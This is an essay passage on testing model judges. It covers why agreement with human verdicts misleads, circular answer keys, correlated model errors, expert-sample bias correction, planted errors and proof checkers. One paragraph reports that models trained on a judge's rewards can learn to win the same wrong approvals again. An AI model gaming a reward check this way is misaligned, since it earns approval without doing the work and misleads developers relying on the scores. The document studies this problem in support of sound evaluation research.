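Most tests of model judges use people's verdicts as the right answers, so a judge is marked wrong when it catches an error that people missed. Suppose reviewers overlook errors in 10 of 100 answers and are right about the other 90. A judge that makes exactly the same mistakes agrees with them 100% of the time, while a judge that is right about all 100 answers agrees with them 90% of the time. A developer who chose between them by agreement would pick the less accurate judge.

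Norman and colleagues' results show how large the distortion can be. They tested the same judges on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness:

| Judge | Agreement with people's votes on MT-Bench | Agreement with correctness labels on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
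| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

These five judges are nearly indistinguishable by their agreement with MT-Bench voters. Yet GPT-4o chose the wrong answer in a third of the JudgeBench pairs, and Opus in fewer than one in twenty. Part of this contrast reflects taste, because the tests use different questions and many on MT-Bench have no single right answer. Still, agreement with people has largely stopped measuring progress in judges, much as a saturated benchmark stops measuring progress in assistants.

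A model judge can agree with people on nearly every response and still miss every error they found. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judge checked whether 105 responses described something accurately. It called every response accurate, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of them (97%) but missed all three inaccuracies they had found.

Human judgments are sometimes so unreliable that a model that closely agreed with them would be a bad judge. In Schmidtová and colleagues' study, only 24% of the crowd workers who marked errors in hotel descriptions passed the attention checks, and experts found that slightly over half of a sample of the workers' marks pointed to no actual error.

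People can also adopt a model judge's view, which makes their agreement with it a weaker test of its accuracy. When voters in the MT-Bench study disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something, but others may have been persuaded by an explanation that was fluent but wrong.

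Standards generated by software can have the same problem. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a software test whose answer key came from a reference program. The developers checked the key by running the same program, so the results matched. A timing error in the program went unnoticed until three language models independently produced identical results that differed from the key.

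That case had a written specification that could show who was right. Agreement among models is weaker evidence when there is nothing else to check it against, because different models tend to make the same errors. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three models discuss how to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. After two rounds the models agreed almost perfectly and were more accurate, but they still settled on some wrong labels even though one of them had started with the right one.

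A flaw in a judge does more harm when developers use its verdicts as training rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty automatic checks in training. Random errors mostly slowed learning, but progress stalled or collapsed when the model could learn to obtain the same wrong approvals again. A judge that consistently overlooks a particular kind of omission gives wrong approvals of this sort, and an assistant can learn to exploit them. The review also found that a check's errors change as the model improves, so accuracy measured before training soon goes out of date.

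### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Evaluators can remove much of a model judge's bias without having experts read every answer. Suppose a judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts then review a random sample of 200, and their approval rate is 6 percentage points lower than the judge's on the same sample. Subtracting this difference from 80% gives a corrected approval rate of 74%.

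Combining the judge's verdicts with the 200 expert verdicts gives a more precise estimate than using the expert verdicts alone. The expert verdicts alone would give a standard error of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 200), or 3.1 points. If the judge's verdicts differ from the experts' on 10% of answers, combining them reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points, almost as good as doubling the number of expert verdicts. The reduction is larger when the judge's verdicts match the experts' more often.

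The corrected figure estimates how the experts would have judged all 10,000 answers. If they would have missed half the subtle errors, the estimate leaves out that half too.

### Tests that don't depend on what people notice

Planted errors avoid the circularity because the evaluator knows where they are. This method applies to more open-ended work than the others, since almost any report or letter contains facts to alter. An evaluator could change the date of the tenant's complaint, cite a repealed law or delete the request for a reply, and then count how often each judge notices. DeepFact used this method to show that specialists were missing errors and that a model's objections could help them.

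The person planting the errors still has to think of them. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their list covers every kind of error, and Litvak notes that nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A judge could catch 99% of planted errors and still miss a common fault that isn't on the list. The method also works only when the planted change is clearly a mistake. Making a letter to a landlord ruder, for example, may or may not make it worse, depending on the landlord.

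Another approach is to wait for the outcome. Whether the landlord repairs the leak provides evidence about the letter that no reader's opinion can. But outcomes are slow and depend on much besides the answer. If one assistant's letters led to repairs in 60% of cases and another's in 55%, an evaluator would need about 1,500 tenants per assistant for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By the time the repairs were done, the developers might have replaced both assistants. A good result can also follow bad advice, as when a landlord gives in to a legal threat that had no basis.

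Repeating a calculation is a quicker way to check a report. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had a model rerun published studies using their released data and code. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of 4,452 articles or their appendices. A discrepancy doesn't necessarily affect an article's conclusion. Readers can check it by rerunning the code instead of trusting the model. This method tests a report's arithmetic, but not whether the question was sensible or the conclusion too strong.

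Models can similarly find faults in the tests themselves. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), human-supervised agents and a separate group of human annotators examined SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. Such audits are easier in programming because a reviewer can run a disputed solution and see what happens.

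Formal proof checkers give the most certainty but apply to the fewest tasks. A proof may still contain mistakes after a model has searched it and found none. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using one model to attack the economic theory that another has written, warns that a false step accepted by both would pass unnoticed. A proof checker verifies every step against fixed rules, so how persuasive an argument sounds has no effect on the result. But someone first has to express the claim in a formal language, which is possible for a theorem and for some properties of a program. For the tenant's letter, a formal version could cover little more than whether the dates and sums are consistent.
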